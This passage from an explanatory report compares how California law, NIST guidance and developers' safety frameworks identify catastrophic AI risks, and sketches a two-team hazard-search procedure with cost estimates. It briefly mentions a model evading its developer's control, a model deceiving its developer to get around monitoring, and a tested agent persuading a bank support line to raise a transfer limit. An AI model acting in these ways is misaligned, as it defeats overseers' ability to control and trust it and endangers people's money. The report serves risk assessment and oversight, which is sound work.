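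- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

The second item leaves out some serious harms. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The risk would fit the definition if the model ran the attack by itself, but might not if the criminals directed the model at every stage. The spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did most but not all of the tactical work, suggests that many real cases will fall in between.

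Large developers have to work back from this definition to capabilities because the law requires them to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk. It doesn't require them to look for harms outside the definition, such as emotional dependence.

Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish a new report when they release a substantially modified model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. These summaries could help with hazards like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the models were on sale.

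One kind of reportable incident is defined by a model's behaviour. A developer must report within 15 days if its model deceives it to get around monitoring or other controls in a way that shows catastrophic risk has materially increased, even if nobody was hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Such reports could alert officials to a danger before anyone has worked out what harm it would cause.

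New harms are harder to add to the law's list. The law requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the list.

### Two drafts of American guidance

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reversed the order of its advice between the 2024 and 2025 drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). Both drafts are voluntary guidelines on deliberate misuse. The table compares their opening steps.

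| Step | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the ways malicious people might misuse the model | Forecast the model's capabilities from similar existing models |
| 2 | Assess the impact of each kind of misuse | List threats based on the forecast capabilities |
| 3 | Estimate the model's capabilities from existing models | Assess the likelihood and impact of each threat |

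In the 2024 draft, developers set a limit on risk for each threat, while in the 2025 draft they match safeguards to each anticipated capability. Outside experts experiment freely with a model in both drafts, but they do so to find gaps in the list of threats in the 2024 draft and to help anticipate what the model will be able to do in the 2025 draft.

Starting with a capability forecast saves developers from studying threats that their model is unlikely to affect. But if the forecast misses a capability, the list of threats may omit every threat that depends on it. A developer whose earlier models were poor at phone conversations might not list voice fraud, then find that its new model handles them fluently. Under the 2024 order of steps, analysts could have listed voice fraud without knowing whether the model would be good at it.

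The 2025 draft partly allows for this. It recommends measuring capabilities more often when forecasts are uncertain, letting experts try unfinished versions of the model, and planning how to add new threats to the list. It also suggests that developers compare past risk assessments with what happened after similar models were released. Doing this for several models would show a developer whether it tended to overstate threats or miss them.

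Later steps in the 2025 draft are closer to the threat-model-first approach. For each threat, the developer describes the actor, the chain of tasks needed to cause harm and how much the model could help with each task, then tests the model on relevant tasks. One capability can need several of these descriptions. The draft's example is automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal group and a government might use differently.

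NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) invited comments on the new draft until 15 March 2025, so the institute's advice was still provisional. Its reversal of the earlier order suggests that the best order was not obvious even to specialists.

### What developers start from

Developers' frameworks have different starting points too. Meta's begins with outcomes, and the table shows four others.

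| Framework | What comes first | What can send the analyst the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | The main foreseeable paths to severe harm | Regular tests, with alerts set below each threshold |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025) | Thresholds of capability | A search for threat models that the company isn't testing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Domains of capability | A threat model for each domain |
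| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Severe harm, defined by deaths or financial losses | Monitoring after release and investigations of incidents |

DeepMind's alerts cover dangerous capabilities that the company already knows about, so they are less useful for finding new ones. But DeepMind does revise the list of capabilities it tracks. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

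Anthropic's 2025 policy was unusually demanding. For each capability threshold, the company had to map the most likely and consequential threat models, then make a convincing case that it hadn't left out any that carried substantial risk. This requirement at least obliges someone to look for gaps, but nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, so its value depends largely on how hard the company looks and who checks its argument. The policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A customer giving an existing model new permissions would not have met that condition by itself.

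The law can directly set a company's starting point, as it does in OpenAI's governance framework. The framework uses the same four categories as the EU's Code and defines cyber offence and weapons risks in almost the same words. Its definition of loss of control adds California's list of crimes, so it covers a model that autonomously commits murder, assault, extortion or theft. The risk tiers then describe capabilities. A model reaches the middle tier for cyber offence if it substantially helps small organisations by removing bottlenecks to scaling up their attacks. Defining that tier requires first studying how attacks work.

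OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could use the rewrite that Axios reported in August 2026 to specify how a surprising test result leads to a new category, as well as what happens when a model passes an existing threshold.

Shared legal categories make companies easier to compare, but they can also give everyone the same blind spots.

The 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, considers the environment a model is deployed in, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables the harm together, rather than starting from one of them. In the earlier invoice example, the environment lets the model change suppliers' bank details, the threat comes from a fraudster impersonating a supplier, and the enabling capability is reading an email and acting on it. Removing the model's permission to change bank details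 would prevent the theft, even though the fraudster and the capability would remain.

An analyst can start from an environment, a source of threat or a capability and fill in the other two. With 5 environments, 5 sources of threat and 20 capabilities, there are 500 combinations. At 15 minutes each, one person could check them in about three weeks, compared with seven years for the 57,000 cases in the earlier example. This is faster because it considers capabilities one at a time, so it would miss an attack that needs three of them together.

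### Scores for finding risks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published an assessment of how well 12 company frameworks cover these tasks. They scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based largely on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|
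| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

The right-hand column combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best score on every criterion for identifying risks would score nearly three times the median, but still less than half the available marks. Most companies could improve a lot by copying existing practices, but they would need new ones to get much beyond 47%. Governance has the highest combined score, which Stelling and colleagues suggest may be because companies can borrow more governance practices from other industries.

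The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most scored close to zero on finding unknown risks. Companies have a reason to keep their written promises vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it isn't clear what would count as a violation. A promise to investigate every unexpected capability would be easier to break than a promise to consider new risks "as appropriate".

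At least three of the twelve companies have since published new documents that the 2025 scores don't cover. Meta revised its framework in April 2026, OpenAI added its governance framework in May, and xAI issued a new version during the year. Meta's revision probably improves its coverage of known risks, since it added loss of control. OpenAI says it draws on internal research, outside experts and governments to identify risks, but does not explain how it would find a risk outside its four categories.

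Stelling and colleagues complained that, without explanations for changes, they could not easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment. Outsiders should find future changes easier to follow, because the EU's Code requires a log of what changed and why, and California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

METR has published a template for safety frameworks, based mainly on a draft of the Code, that puts known unacceptable risks in one part and processes for discovering and assessing risks in another. This is a simple improvement, because a company with no way of finding new risks would have to leave an obvious gap in the second part.

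### A combined procedure

A developer could build a fuller procedure mostly from parts of these rules and frameworks. For example, a company might be preparing an AI agent that answers the phone, reads invoices and drafts payments for small businesses.

Two teams search for hazards separately, and neither sees the other's list. One team starts from harms such as payment fraud and writes scenarios. The other explores what the model can do with the tools and permissions that customers will have. Both teams work on the same version of the model. The first records the capabilities its scenarios require, and the second records the capabilities it finds, so that someone can compare their results.

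**The teams compare lists.** They merge duplicates and send vague entries back for more detail. The result might include these four capabilities:

| Capability | Do the scenarios need it? | Did the open-ended tests reveal it? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a convincing phone conversation | Yes | Yes | Check whether the model is good enough for the scenario |
| Moving money through several accounts | Yes | No | Build a test |
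| Imitating a particular person's voice | No | Yes | Write threat models |
| Remembering thousands of callers | No | Yes | Write threat models |

Because the teams specialise, capture-recapture would probably overestimate how many hazards remain.

Testers check the capabilities that appear only in the threat scenarios. For example, they build a simulated bank and ask the model to move money through several accounts. The model fails, which makes one fraud scenario less worrying for now. But during the test it persuades the bank's support line to raise a transfer limit. Nobody had listed this ability, so the testers report it to the people writing threat models.

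**They write threat models for the capabilities that only the tests revealed.** Voice imitation could make the help-desk attack described earlier possible. The model might also need to find personal details about the employee it imitates, so the testers can measure that ability too. The model's good memory might lead lonely customers to start phoning the business for company.

**The company decides what to track** only after both searches, by applying its criteria. It records every hazard it sets aside, along with the reason and the team responsible for that hazard. If customers later become dependent on the phone agent, the company can find out whether it missed the hazard or excluded it, and which team should have been watching.

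**They repeat the work when something changes.** The triggers in the EU's Code are a good basis for deciding when to do this: new capabilities, new tools, new uses, serious incidents and near misses. The company doesn't have to start from scratch. If it lets the agent send payments instead of only drafting them, it should reassess every scenario involving money, but the voice tests may still be valid. The European Commission likewise lets developers reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

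The teams can pause when a round of work produces nothing that would change a test or a safeguard. More rounds would still miss hazards that neither approach can find. For those, the company would have to rely on monitoring after release and on safeguards that work against more than one kind of harm.

### The cost, and what to do when time is short

Following up the teams' findings probably takes most of the work. For example, two teams of four people working for 20 days would use 160 person-days, and comparing their lists might take another 10. Suppose the comparison leads to ten threat models, at 5 person-days each, and six new tests. Under the EU's Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so with two people on each test, the six tests would take 6 × 2 × 20 = 240 person-days.

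160 + 10 + 50 + 240 = 460 person-days

The second search team accounts for only 80 of these, or about 17%. A company that wants to save money might therefore do better to screen its findings more strictly than to drop one of the searches, but strict screening also discards some serious hazards.

Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Twenty business days is four weeks, slightly longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's August warning about Astra and the model's release. A company on that schedule could not complete a new round of such tests between a surprising result and the release, so it would have to delay the release, restrict access or accept weaker evidence.

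If there isn't time to do both searches properly, one good search can be better than two superficial ones. Suppose a model has 20 serious hazards. Either approach could find 8, only threat-model-first could find another 6, and only capability-first could find the last 6. Each approach takes a team half a week to set up. After that, each week of work finds half of the hazards that the approach can find but hasn't yet found.

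| Time available to one team | Expected finds using one approach | Expected finds splitting the time equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 weeks | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| 6 weeks | 13.7 | 17.6 |

With only two weeks, a team that uses both approaches loses too much time setting up each one. By six weeks, a team using one approach has found nearly all of the 14 hazards it can find, and more work adds very little. The point at which using both becomes better depends on the invented numbers. If each approach could find 16 of the hazards, including only 2 that the other would miss, a single approach would still be slightly ahead after three weeks, by 14.8 hazards to 14.

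The best approach depends on what the company has already done. A company with no threat models should probably start from severe harms, and the risk-first teams' results in the car-industry experiments support this. A company releasing a successor to a model it has assessed thoroughly already has a list of harms and can rerun the old tests with fairly little effort. It would probably learn more by giving a few skilled people two weeks to find out what the new model can do that the old one couldn't.

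When only the permissions have changed, the company should start by checking each one against what the model can already do. For the phone agent, this might take an afternoon.
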